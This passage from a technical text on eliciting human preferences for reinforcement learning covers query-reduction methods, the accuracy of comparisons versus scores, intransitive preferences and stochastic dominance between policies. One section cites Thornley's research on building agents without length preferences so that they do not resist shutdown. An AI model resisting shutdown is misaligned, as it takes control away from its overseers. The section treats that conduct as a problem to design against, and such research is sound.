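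Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions cannot exceed a polynomial in the size of the problem. This rules out exponential growth, but the total can still tax a tutor's patience. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, reduced it with three changes:

- **Delay.** The program waits until it has calculated the lists for all the actions. If a third action turns out to beat two others, it never has to ask which of those two is better.
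- **Order.** It starts with the most informative question. One way to find it is to draw 5,000 feasible reward functions at random and choose the question that splits them most evenly.
- **Early tolerance.** In the first rounds, it accepts a comparison that is only nearly certain, because later rounds can correct small errors. The tolerance shrinks towards zero.

They tested the changes on the server problem and the hand-washing system. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs, rounded to whole numbers.

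| Problem | Original method | With delay | With delay and order | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 189 | 109 | 87 | 66 |
| Hand-washing | 170 | 115 | 78 | 71 |

In random problems with 300 states and 10 levels of reward, the three changes reduced the number from about 120 to about 40. The number of reward levels affected the count much more than the number of states did.

The 66 comparisons for the servers are far fewer than the roughly 200 bound queries, but the two figures don't measure the same work. Before the comparisons can start, someone has to supply a complete order of the rewards. The questions can also be harder to picture. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues argue that comparisons demand much less mental effort than setting rewards, yet with 10 levels of reward, each side of a question can contain 10 different fractional quantities. They counted questions in their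 experiments but did not measure how hard people would find them.

### Asking about imagined runs

So far, the program has needed to know the effects of actions to choose its questions. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill removed this requirement in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Their method, EARS, learns a reward function without running a policy in the real world or a simulator. This matters when trials are slow or dangerous, such as trials of lockdown rules in a pandemic.

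EARS begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder in the task and the other a facilitator. They produce a short list of measurable features from a description of the task and of what the agent can observe. Examples include the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. They also guess the range of each feature's total over a complete run. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so only the weights remain to be found.

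The program then generates runs by drawing a total for each feature at random from its range. It might ask whether a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases is better than looser rules with more critical cases. The two runs in a question differ in at most two features, so they are easier to compare. If the answers contain no errors, each one again narrows a set of feasible weights. The program looks for pairs that feasible weights rank in opposite ways and asks about the pair with the most disagreement.

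Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of a pandemic, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two hidden reward functions for each. They measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 introduced by Muslimani and colleagues. In one set of tests, a language model answered the questions after reading the kind of description of the aims that a careful person might write. The alternative was to have a language model write the reward function directly from the same description.

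For insulin treatment with an emphasis on health risks, EARS scored 0.85 and direct writing 0.27. When the emphasis was on the cost of treatment and the risk of death, EARS scored 0.89 and direct writing 0.79. But for traffic control that had to balance speed against safe distances, EARS scored about zero and direct writing 0.27. Each score is an average of only three runs.

The method also needs many answers. When the hidden reward functions supplied them, EARS used 1,000 error-free comparisons or 2,000 noisy ones. One likely reason is that it has no information about which policies are possible. Given the two routes for the parcel, a program needs to find out only whether $b$ is above 0.7. Without them, it has to measure $b$ accurately enough to compare any pair of routes. Answering a thousand questions would be a much greater burden for a doctor than for a language model.

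No human has yet answered questions from EARS. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that imagined runs may be physically impossible, and they leave open whether people can judge them sensibly. For example, a run might have almost no infections but overflowing hospitals.

### Assumptions behind the questions

All these methods assume that the expert's preferences fit a reward function summed over the steps of an episode. In the hand-washing system, the penalty for a prompt depends only on how intrusive it is. If two prompts in a row annoy a person more than twice as much as one, no value of that penalty is right. Bound queries would not reveal the problem, because the expert answers questions about each reward separately and some additive reward function will always fit the answers. The state already records the last prompt, so the designer could make the penalty depend on it, but someone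 would first have to notice that it matters.

The basic methods also assume that the expert makes no mistakes. Suppose the owner of the passport mistakenly chooses the gamble on the first question, at $p = 0.5$. The program infers that $b$ is below 0.5. After six more answers, all correct, it places $b$ between 0.492 and 0.5, and the robot takes the shortcut with the passport. The program asks only questions that earlier answers have left open, so the later answers never contradict the mistake.

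*Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, by Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, describes a program that uses a probabilistic model of the tutor's answers and asks a question only when the model can't predict the answer with enough confidence. The program also learns by trying actions in a simulator, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities in advance. In tests on random problems, its policies were on average less than 1% worse than those learned by asking the tutor every time.

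The program consulted the tutor for roughly 10% to 20% of its comparisons. Each run lasted 100,000 steps with at least one comparison per step, so even 10% comes to at least 10,000 questions. In this form, tolerating errors while learning the environment requires far more answers than a person could give.

When a program relies on known probabilities to ask the expert for less detail, errors in those probabilities can leave it without enough information to choose. Suppose the shortcut actually delivers the parcel early only 60% of the time. The threshold for $b$ is then 0.6, so the owner's statement that $b$ is below 0.7 no longer settles the choice. If the robot had measured $b$ precisely, it could recalculate which option is better.

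Finally, the methods rely on people to judge gambles consistently. Suppose an owner is indifferent between a late parcel and a 70% chance of an early one, where the parcel is otherwise lost. The owner should then also be indifferent between a 50% chance of "late" and a 35% chance of "early", because both gambles have an expected utility of 0.35. But psychologists have found that many people give extra weight to certainty, so they prefer the late parcel when it is guaranteed and switch to the early one when both options are risky. A value of $b$ measured against a certain outcome may therefore lead a robot to choose the wrong one of two risky routes. The single question at $p = 0.7$ avoids this problem because it describes the choice the robot faces.

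Comparisons of reward bundles can hide the same difficulty. In the two-state example, 0.25 of the 1.25 big rewards represents a 50% chance of a big reward, counted at half weight. A tutor who sees only the total has no opportunity to say that the risk matters. In their work on the hand-washing system, Regan and Boutilier suggested that future research could instead ask people to compare two complete sequences of states and actions.

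## Asking only for a ranking of complete episodes

To rank episodes, an expert only has to say which of two complete runs is better, or that they tie. The expert doesn't have to judge gambles or assign a number to each step. Each comparison covers whole runs, so in the hand-washing example, a person who finds two prompts in a row more than twice as annoying as one can rank the run with two prompts lower. However, there are usually far too many runs to rank.

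### How many comparisons a ranking takes

Twenty episodes can be ranked without ties in 20! ways, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. In the worst case, comparing two episodes rules out at most half of the remaining orders. Since 20! lies between 2⁶¹ and 2⁶², every method based on such comparisons needs at least 62 of them in the worst case. A sorting method called merge insertion never needs more than 62. Comparing every pair would take 190.

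Finding only the best of the 20 episodes takes 19 comparisons. The expert compares two episodes, keeps the better one, compares it with a third, and continues through the rest. No method can do it in fewer, because each of the other 19 episodes has to lose at least once and each comparison has only one loser.

These numbers are manageable, but real tasks have many more episodes. An agent that chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of actions, so there are at least that many episodes, and more if the same actions can have different results. Ranking a million episodes would take over 19 million comparisons. An expert who spent ten seconds on each comparison and never stopped would need about six years. Finding only the best episode would take four months.

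### Ranking by a rule

Gilbert and colleagues avoid this by letting a rule do the ranking. The rule summarizes everything that has happened so far in a single wealth level and updates the level after each step. If $w_t$ is the level after $t$ steps and $d_t$ describes what happened in step $t$, then

$$w_t = w_{t-1} \circ d_t.$$

The starting level is $w_0$, and $\circ$ is the rule that combines the old level with the new step. The final wealth level is the ordinary undiscounted return if the descriptions are numbers, $w_0$ is zero, and $\circ$ is addition. The descriptions and levels don't have to be numbers, but the final levels need an order from worst to best and a measure of distance. The number of ranks between two levels can serve as that distance.

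Suppose the delivery robot is carrying a vase. Each step of its journey is smooth, includes a bump or includes a drop, and the wealth level is the condition of the vase. The vase starts intact, and this table gives the rule:

| Condition before the step | After a smooth step | After a bump | After a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Scuffed | Broken |
| Scuffed | Scuffed | Scuffed | Broken |
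| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The owner ranks intact above scuffed and scuffed above broken. A journey of 20 steps can follow any of about 3.5 billion sequences of smooth steps, bumps and drops, and the table's nine entries are enough to rank them all. For example, a journey with a smooth step, a bump, a smooth step and a bump ends with a scuffed vase, so it ties with a journey that has only one bump. Under a fixed numeric penalty for each bump, the second bump would have counted as much as the first.

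The table works because this owner cares about only one thing. If the owner also cares whether the vase arrives on time, the table needs six levels instead of three, and the owner has to decide whether a scuffed vase on time is better than an intact one that is late. Every further criterion multiplies the number of levels. In the most general case that Gilbert and colleagues allow, each group of tied episodes has its own level and no shorter summary exists, so the expert still has to rank the episodes themselves.

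Writing the ranking rule is also a design task, much like writing a reward function. A wrong entry in the table misranks every journey that uses it. Gilbert and colleagues used numeric rewards in their experiments for simplicity, so they did not test whether people find ranking rules easier to write than reward functions.

### Are comparisons more accurate than scores?

An expert who can't rank every episode could still compare a sample of them, or give each one a score. Researchers often prefer comparisons because they expect people to compare episodes more reliably than they score them.

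*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) tested this with two language models as judges. The judges read 2,046 short descriptions of how attempts to land a simulated spacecraft continued from a given moment. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked small groups of descriptions, and compared some of them two at a time. For pairs of descriptions, Yu then checked whether each method favoured the same one as the simulation's built-in reward. The table shows how often they agreed, counting a tie as half right, so guessing would achieve 50%.

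| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each description | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Ranking a group | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Comparing two | 65.2% | 66.0% |

The first two rows cover 6,792 pairs, and the last covers 823 of them. Comparing and ranking were about 7 to 10 points more accurate than scoring. One reason is that the judges used the scale coarsely. Flash gave 731 of the descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half the pairs tied. When its scores differed, they favoured the right description about 61% of the time.

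When two outcomes were nearly equal, every method performed close to chance. The overall figures also understate how well the judges did, because the simulation's reward did not quite match the stated goal of coming to rest on the pad. The judges often saw little difference between a spacecraft that had landed and one that had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the spacecraft was already standing still on both legs, and the simulation withheld the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly.

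With human raters there is often no true ranking to check against, so researchers measure how well the raters agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to each score 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on four aspects, such as composition. After a two-day break, each specialist compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same five criteria. Their agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

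The specialists used the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, so a 3 could be a good or a poor mark depending on who gave it. Comparisons remove this problem, but the problem matters less when a program learns from a single expert, who only has to use the scale consistently. The specialists had also seen all the paintings before they began comparing them, which may have helped.

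Other studies found smaller differences or none. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) had professional translators either mark the errors in one translation at a time or choose the better of two. Choosing raised agreement only from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.24 for English to German, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two methods produced almost identical rankings of the translation systems. Agreement was highest, at 0.25 and 0.36, when the translators saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in both. So part of the benefit may come from seeing the alternatives together and examining them closely, whether the translators then choose between them or mark their errors.

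In the study closest to ranking episodes, *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people taught simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single video clips as good or bad and another 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips. The robots that learned from ratings performed as well as those that learned from comparisons, or better. However, only six or seven people taught each task, and the clips lasted one or two seconds, so we can learn little from the study about judging long episodes.

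The form of the question can also change what people pay attention to. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated answers from language models one at a time and later rated them in pairs. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the two sets of ratings disagreed about which answer was better or whether the answers tied. The researchers suggest that people notice different qualities when they see two answers together. The disagreement doesn't show which set of ratings was closer to what the annotators wanted.

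### The effort of comparing

Even if comparisons are more reliable, they can take more work. The painting specialists spent about 7 hours on scores and 108 hours on comparisons. Most of the difference came from the number of judgments, since each specialist had 50 paintings to score but 612 pairs to compare. Sorting could reduce that number, but ranking 50 paintings on just one aspect takes at least 215 comparisons in the worst case.

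Studies have produced conflicting results on whether a single rating or a single comparison is quicker and easier. White and colleagues' participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparisons more demanding. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people who judged the gestures of animated characters were about six seconds faster per page when they compared, and they agreed with each other more. The users in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found it slightly easier to choose between two robot trajectories, with "About Equal" as a possible answer, than to give feedback on a scale.

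For some people the number of questions matters most. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave. A full set of comparisons had 153 questions, and participants answered 41 on average before the researchers stopped them after half an hour. A questionnaire that asked directly for the speed, distance and number of notifications they wanted took about four minutes. Such a questionnaire is possible only when a few settings describe the whole behaviour.

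An expert can also combine the two methods. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use quick ratings to find promising candidates and then comparisons to choose among them. With 20 episodes, an expert might give each one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and approve five. Ranking those five takes at most seven comparisons, so the expert makes at most 27 judgments instead of 62. The other 15 episodes remain unranked, and a careless thumbs-down can exclude the best episode. Goldberger and Rudi's more flexible version, which can return to earlier candidates, outperformed existing methods in simulations.

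### Differences too small to notice

All these savings require the expert's preferences to form a strict weak ordering. If an expert ranks $h$ above $h'$ and $h'$ above $h''$, a sorting program infers that $h$ ranks above $h''$ without having the expert compare them. When the expert's preferences violate the ordering's conditions, the program infers a wrong answer.

The coffee cups described earlier, each sweeter than the last by an unnoticeable amount, come from a 1956 paper by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Episodes can differ in the same way. Suppose the parcel's owner wants quick deliveries but doesn't notice differences under a minute. Three deliveries take 10 minutes, 10 minutes 40 seconds, and 11 minutes 20 seconds. The owner ties the first with the second and the second with the third, but ranks the first above the third. A program that assumes ties are transitive would conclude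 that all three tie. With enough small steps, it would conclude that a ten-minute delivery ties with a ten-hour one.

Luce proposed a weaker kind of ordering, the semiorder, in which one option ranks above another only if the difference exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$h \succ h' \iff u(h) > u(h') + \delta.$$

A program that uses this model can recover differences that the owner doesn't notice. The owner ranks the first delivery above the third but calls the second and third equal. The first must therefore have a higher utility than the second, although the owner called the first two equal as well.

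### Winning on most criteria

People's preferences may not be transitive when they compare options by counting the criteria on which each is better. In an experiment that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1954, 62 students chose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen gave circular answers, as someone would by always picking the partner who was better on two of the three.

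The same can happen with three journeys of the delivery robot:

| Journey | Speed | Care with the parcel | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| C | Middle | Worst | Best |

B beats A on care and quietness, C beats B on speed and quietness, and A beats C on speed and care. An owner who prefers whichever option wins on most criteria therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

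A program that sorts efficiently would never detect this circle, because after two answers it infers the third instead of asking a question that seems unnecessary. The resulting ranking depends on which two pairs it asks about. If it asks about A and B and then about B and C, it puts C first. If it skips the comparison of A and B, it puts A first, and if it skips the comparison of B and C, it puts B first.

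Zhao and colleagues had enough extra comparisons to check whether each specialist's preferences were transitive. Depending on the specialist, between 0.1% and 4.5% of triples of paintings violated transitivity. Random answers without ties would make 25% of triples circular, so these specialists were fairly consistent. But four of the five questions they answered concerned a single aspect of a painting, which leaves less room for majority counting than comparing whole episodes does.

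Some preferences that look circular are not. Shankar and colleagues give an example of what they call intransitive preferences, in which a user prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a fast, silent robot because it might startle them. The user could still rank the four combinations without a circle, from best to worst: fast and talkative, slow and silent, slow and talkative, fast and silent. This ranking cannot be produced by scoring speed and silence separately and adding the scores, but ranking whole episodes does not require that.

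### Episodes that do not compare

Even someone with consistent preferences may have no preference between some episodes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents like this on purpose, so that they do not resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes that an agent should have a preference between two episodes only if they have the same length. Such an agent does not prefer a longer episode to a shorter one, which removes one reason to prevent a shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents towards this behaviour in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to prolong the game.

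An agent of this kind might prefer more coins to fewer in games of the same length. It would then prefer three coins in a 5-step game to two coins in a 5-step game, but have no preference between either of these and four coins in a 10-step game. As with the expert who had "no idea", recording these missing preferences as ties would force the two 5-step games to tie with each other.

A small improvement to one episode shows the difference between a tie and a missing preference. If the agent were indifferent between the short game with two coins and the long game with four, adding a third coin to the short game would make the agent prefer it. Under Thornley's condition, the agent would still have no preference between them. More time or information might help an expert who is unsure how two episodes compare, but it wouldn't give this agent a preference, because the designers want it to lack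 one.

### Several utilities at once

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) replaces the complete ranking with a partial preorder. The relation "at least as good as", written $\succsim$, only has to be transitive and hold between every episode and itself. Two episodes tie if each is at least as good as the other, and are incomparable if neither is.

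A single utility can't represent incomparable episodes, because any two numbers are either equal or in order. Drago and colleagues therefore give each episode a list of $m$ utilities. One episode is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every utility in the list:

$$h \succsim h' \iff u_i(h) \ge u_i(h') \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \ldots, m.$$

If each episode is better on some utility, the two are incomparable. For the agent that collects coins, two utilities are enough:

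| Episode | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, 3 coins | 4 | 2 |
| 5 steps, 2 coins | 3 | 1 |
| 10 steps, 4 coins | 2 | 4 |
| 10 steps, 3 coins | 1 | 3 |

The first utility ranks every short game above every long one, and the second does the reverse. Among games of the same length, both rank those with more coins higher. The two utilities therefore give the same order for any two games of the same length and opposite orders for any two of different lengths, as Thornley's condition requires. The same construction works for any number of lengths, with one utility ranking shorter games higher and the other ranking longer games higher.

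Drago and colleagues show that finding the smallest number of utilities is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of episodes. Even checking whether three utilities are enough is hard, according to Drago, Mussi and Metelli in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, a workshop version of the paper. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, fast methods can't even guarantee a good approximation.

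Drago and colleagues offer a faster method that may use more utilities than necessary. It divides the episodes into chains, each of which the preferences rank completely, and builds one utility per chain. The number of chains equals the size of the largest group of episodes in which no two are comparable. If the coin game can have 20 different lengths, one game of each length makes such a group of 20, so the method produces 20 utilities when two would be enough.

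A partial preorder can also represent Luce's deliveries if we treat differences too small to notice as missing preferences. It still cannot contain May's circles. But an owner who values speed, care and quietness could use these as the three utilities, so that one journey ranks above another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on one. Journeys A, B and C are then incomparable, and their ranking no longer forms a circle because the owner doesn't have to choose between them.

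Allowing episodes to be incomparable can give the expert more work. In a complete ranking, many answers follow from earlier ones, so 62 comparisons can be enough for 20 episodes. If no two of the 20 are comparable, no answer implies any other, and the expert has to consider all 190 pairs.

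## Which choices a ranking settles and which it leaves open

Suppose an expert has ranked every episode against every other, with no cycles. Whether this ranking determines what an agent should do depends mainly on whether chance affects the results of the agent's actions.

### When nothing happens by chance

In a fully predictable world, choosing a policy amounts to choosing an episode, so the agent can choose the highest-ranked episode it can produce. Choosing at random would not help, because it could only add episodes that rank the same or lower.

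The sizes of the utilities make no difference when each road has a certain outcome. If the parcel always arrived early by one road, always arrived late by another and was always lost on a third, the owner of the cake and the owner of the passport would both want the first road.

The same ranking works in any other predictable environment with the same episodes. For example, the expert's ranking of a robot's journeys stays the same when a road closure makes some of them impossible.

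A ranking leaves ties open, but the expert considers tied episodes equally good, so the agent can choose either. The order of the episodes below the best one matters only if the best one becomes unreachable. For example, if an expert has picked out only the best of 20 journeys, the robot can take that journey today. If roadworks block it tomorrow, the ranking doesn't determine which of the other 19 to take. If the expert found the best journey through a knockout tournament, they compared it with at most five others. The second-best journey must be one of those, so finding it takes at most four more comparisons.

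Chance makes the problem harder, because each policy is then a lottery over episodes. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) point out in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* that methods for predictable environments can't compare lotteries.

### Stochastic dominance

Even when outcomes are uncertain, a ranking settles the choice between two policies if the first stochastically dominates the second, meaning that the first is at least as likely to reach or exceed every rank and more likely to reach or exceed some rank.

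To state this precisely, number the ranks from 1 (worst) to $n$ (best), with tied episodes sharing a rank. Let $u_k$ be the utility of rank $k$, so that $u_1 < u_2 < \ldots < u_n$, and let $Q_\pi(k)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces an episode of rank $k$ or better. Drago and colleagues proved that $\pi$ has at least as high an expected utility as $\pi'$ under every utility that agrees with the ranking exactly when

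$$Q_\pi(k) \ge Q_{\pi'}(k) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

A short proof treats utility as a staircase. Every episode has at least the lowest utility, $u_1$. An episode of rank 2 or better also gains the step $u_2 - u_1$, one of rank 3 or better gains $u_3 - u_2$ as well, and so on. The expected utility is therefore

$$J_u(\pi) = u_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n} (u_k - u_{k-1})\, Q_\pi(k),$$

and the difference between the two policies is

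$$J_u(\pi) - J_u(\pi') = \sum_{k=2}^{n} (u_k - u_{k-1})\,\bigl(Q_\pi(k) - Q_{\pi'}(k)\bigr).$$

Every step $u_k - u_{k-1}$ is positive. If $\pi$ is at least as likely as the other policy to reach each rank, no term is negative, so $\pi$ is at least as good however large the steps are. If $\pi$ is also more likely to reach some rank, it is strictly better.

Now suppose $\pi$ is less likely than $\pi'$ to reach some rank $k$. Under a utility with a huge step up to rank $k$ and tiny steps everywhere else, the negative term outweighs all the others, so $\pi'$ is better. The ranking allows such a utility because it doesn't limit the sizes of the steps.

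Drago and colleagues illustrate the problem with three episodes. One policy produces the best and the middle episode with probability 0.5 each. The other produces the best with probability 0.8 and the worst with probability 0.2. The last two columns of the table use two sets of utilities, listed from the best episode to the worst.

| Policy | Chance of the best | Chance of the middle or better | Expected utility with 4, 2, 0 | Expected utility with 4, 2, −2 |
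|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Both sets of utilities fit the ranking, but a different policy is better under each. The first policy is better exactly when the step from worst to middle is more than 1.5 times the step from middle to best.

A policy can be ahead at most ranks and still fail to dominate. In another of their examples, one policy produces four episodes, ordered from best to worst, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the other produces them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The first policy is more likely to produce the best episode, and also one of the best two, but it is twice as likely to produce the worst. If the episodes have utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first policy's expected utility is higher by 0.2. If the utilities are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the second's is higher by 0.4.

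When one lottery dominates another, people with very different utilities can agree on which is better. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) explains that if everyone's utility rises with the ranking, moving to a dominating lottery makes everyone better off.

### The guarded shortcut

The parcel example has only two probabilities to compare. Suppose the robot can also take the shortcut with a guard, who recovers any parcel that would otherwise be lost. A recovered parcel arrives late.

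| Route | Chance of early | Chance of late or better |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Guarded shortcut | 0.7 | 1 |

Neither of the original routes dominates the other, so the choice between them depended on whether the utility $b$ of a late parcel was above 0.7. The guarded shortcut dominates both. Its expected utility is $0.7 + 0.3b$, which is $0.7(1-b)$ more than the main road's and $0.3b$ more than the unguarded shortcut's. Both differences are positive for every $b$ between 0 and 1. The robot can therefore send both the cake and the passport by the guarded shortcut without asking either owner about $b$.

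Tarp and Østerdal (2007) show in *Multivariate Discrete First Order Stochastic Dominance* how to define dominance without using utilities: one distribution dominates another exactly when it can be obtained by repeatedly moving probability from an outcome to a better one. Adding the guard to the shortcut moves a probability of 0.3 from "lost" to "late". Going from the main road to the guarded shortcut moves 0.7 from "late" to "early". But going from the main road to the unguarded shortcut moves 0.7 from "late" to "early" and 0.3 from "late" to "lost", so neither route dominates the other.

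This gives even someone who rejects the axioms of expected utility a reason to prefer a dominating policy. In 100 trips by the shortcut, the guard would turn about 30 losses into late deliveries and leave the other 70 outcomes unchanged. If the guard costs nothing, anyone with this ranking would seem to have little reason to object.

Dominance is also a demanding test. Even if the unguarded shortcut delivered the parcel early 99.9% of the time and lost it the other 0.1%, it wouldn't dominate the main road, because an owner with $b = 0.9995$ would rather have the parcel late for certain.

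### Undominated policies

A complete ranking of episodes therefore gives only a partial ranking of policies. A policy is undominated if no other policy dominates it. Without the guard, the main road, the shortcut and every random choice between them are all undominated, because taking the shortcut more often raises both the chance of an early parcel and the chance of a lost one.

Colaço Carr and colleagues can guarantee that some policy is at least as good as all others because they start from a complete and consistent ranking of lotteries, which provides more information than a ranking of episodes.

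An agent can safely discard a dominated policy, because the policy that dominates it has a higher expected utility for any expert utilities that agree with the ranking.

To discard as many policies as possible, the agent should also consider policies that choose at random. Suppose a third route, through the back streets, delivers the parcel early with probability 0.1, late with 0.8 and never with 0.1. Neither the main road nor the shortcut dominates it. But a robot that takes the shortcut one time in three and the main road otherwise also loses the parcel 10% of the time, and it delivers early about 23% of the time, so this mixture dominates the back streets. No owner would choose the back streets, because the main road is better if $b$ is above 0.5 and the shortcut is better if $b$ is below 0.75.

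When the agent can choose at random, every policy that remains undominated is optimal for at least one utility that agrees with the ranking. The agent can't rule out any of these policies without learning more about the expert's preferences.

How much the ranking settles depends partly on the number of ranks. If there are only two, success and failure, the agent should choose the policy most likely to succeed. *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable* (Fried, 2019) shows that, with $m$ ranks, the probability that one of two randomly drawn distributions dominates the other is $2/m$. Dominance settles every comparison with two ranks, two-thirds of them with three, and a tenth with 20. Real policies are not random draws, so these figures are only a rough guide, but each extra rank adds a condition that a policy has to meet to dominate another.

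A more detailed ranking can settle fewer choices. Suppose an owner ranks a late parcel equal to a lost one. Only the chance of an early delivery then matters, so the shortcut dominates the main road. If the owner instead ranks late above lost, neither route dominates.

### When some episodes are not comparable

The use of dominance to compare policies goes back to earlier work on reinforcement learning from preferences. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues noted that the standard approach simplifies the comparison twice, first by turning each episode into a number and then by reducing each distribution of numbers to its average. They wanted to use feedback that isn't numeric, like the symbols chess annotators use for "white is better" or "white has the upper hand". These symbols have a clear order but don't give white's chance of winning.

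Fürnkranz and colleagues directly compared the distributions over episodes that policies produce. They also allowed some pairs of episodes to be incomparable, which can happen when a medical treatment has several goals. For each episode, their test compares how likely each policy is to produce something at least as good. One policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to do so for every episode and more likely for at least one.

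For a complete ranking, this test is ordinary stochastic dominance. If some episodes are incomparable, the test no longer guarantees that every utility gives the same preference. The lecture notes *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) prove that this guarantee requires comparing the probabilities of all upper sets. An upper set is a group of episodes that includes everything at least as good as any of its members.

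Suppose the owner of the robot with the vase ranks an intact vase that arrives on time highest and a scuffed vase that arrives late lowest, but does not compare a scuffed vase that arrives on time with an intact one that arrives late. The probabilities below come from an example by Rahmani and colleagues with four outcomes ordered in this way.

| Outcome | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
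| On time and intact | 0 | 0.3 |
| On time but scuffed | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Late but intact | 0.3 | 0 |
| Late and scuffed | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The risky policy dominates under Fürnkranz and colleagues' test. It is more likely to produce the best outcome, and for every other outcome, the two policies are equally likely to do at least that well.

Rahmani and colleagues also describe a test that compares policies by their chance of avoiding each outcome and everything worse. The steady policy dominates by that test because it is more likely to avoid a vase that is both late and scuffed, and the policies are equal in the other cases.

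Under the test that uses all upper sets, neither policy dominates. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the steady policy is better exactly when the utilities of the two middle outcomes add up to more than 1. The owner's ranking does not determine whether they do, so it does not support the conclusions of the two simpler tests. The simpler tests do need fewer comparisons. If 20 outcomes are all incomparable with each other, there are 2²⁰ upper sets, or more than a million, while each simpler test needs only about 20 comparisons.

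### The cost of checking dominance

Once the probabilities are known, checking whether one policy dominates another under a complete ranking takes one comparison per rank. Drago and colleagues point out that the time grows only linearly with the number of episodes, but that number can be enormous.

A rule that sorts episodes into a few ranks makes this easier. The table for the vase's condition has three ranks, so the agent needs just two probabilities for each policy. Rahmani and colleagues use a similar device, an automaton that updates an episode's standing after every step. They combine it with the MDP and treat the probability of each relevant group of outcomes as a separate objective. Standard multi-objective planning software can then find undominated policies.

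Checking whether one policy dominates another seems much harder when the ranking is incomplete. Drago and colleagues show that one policy dominates another if it does so under every complete ranking consistent with the expert's preferences. With 20 episodes, there can be up to 20! such rankings. The researchers had no fast way to check dominance and conjectured that the problem is computationally hard.

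*First-order dominance* (2017) gives a faster check by treating the comparison as a transportation problem. The first policy is at least as good as the second under every utility if the second policy's probabilities can be turned into the first's without moving any probability to an episode that is worse or incomparable. With 20 episodes, there are at most 400 pairs of episodes to move probability between, and known algorithms solve transportation problems in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of episodes. The conjecture is therefore wrong if the size of the problem is measured by the number of episodes.

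Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, also check dominance efficiently, using linear programming. But the number of episodes can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and no such method removes this difficulty.

### Whether the gap is a defect

Weng accepts dominance as a rational condition but argues that a useful method should refine it to settle more comparisons. One simple refinement is to choose the policy with the highest chance of the best outcome and use lower ranks only to break ties. In the parcel example, this rule would choose the shortcut even if the shortcut delivered early only 1% of the time and lost the parcel the other 99%. Weng rejected the same rule for step rewards because one top reward would outweigh a hundred of the next best.

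The practical reason to close gaps in the ranking is that an agent must act. A robot that waits at the depot because neither route dominates the other is still making a choice, probably a bad one.

Jansen and colleagues, by contrast, accept incomparability. They compare machine-learning classifiers by several measures of quality on many data sets, and deliberately leave two classifiers unranked when the evidence doesn't separate them. Forcing a complete order can cause problems. For example, when a method averages ranks, adding a third classifier can reverse the order of the first two.

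The cake and passport example is a stronger reason to leave the gap. The two owners would choose different routes but give the same ranking. A rule that uses only the ranking and the probabilities has to treat both parcels alike, so it can't give both owners the route they want. A better algorithm couldn't fix this, because neither owner has supplied the missing information, so the gap is better seen as an accurate record of what the expert hasn't specified.

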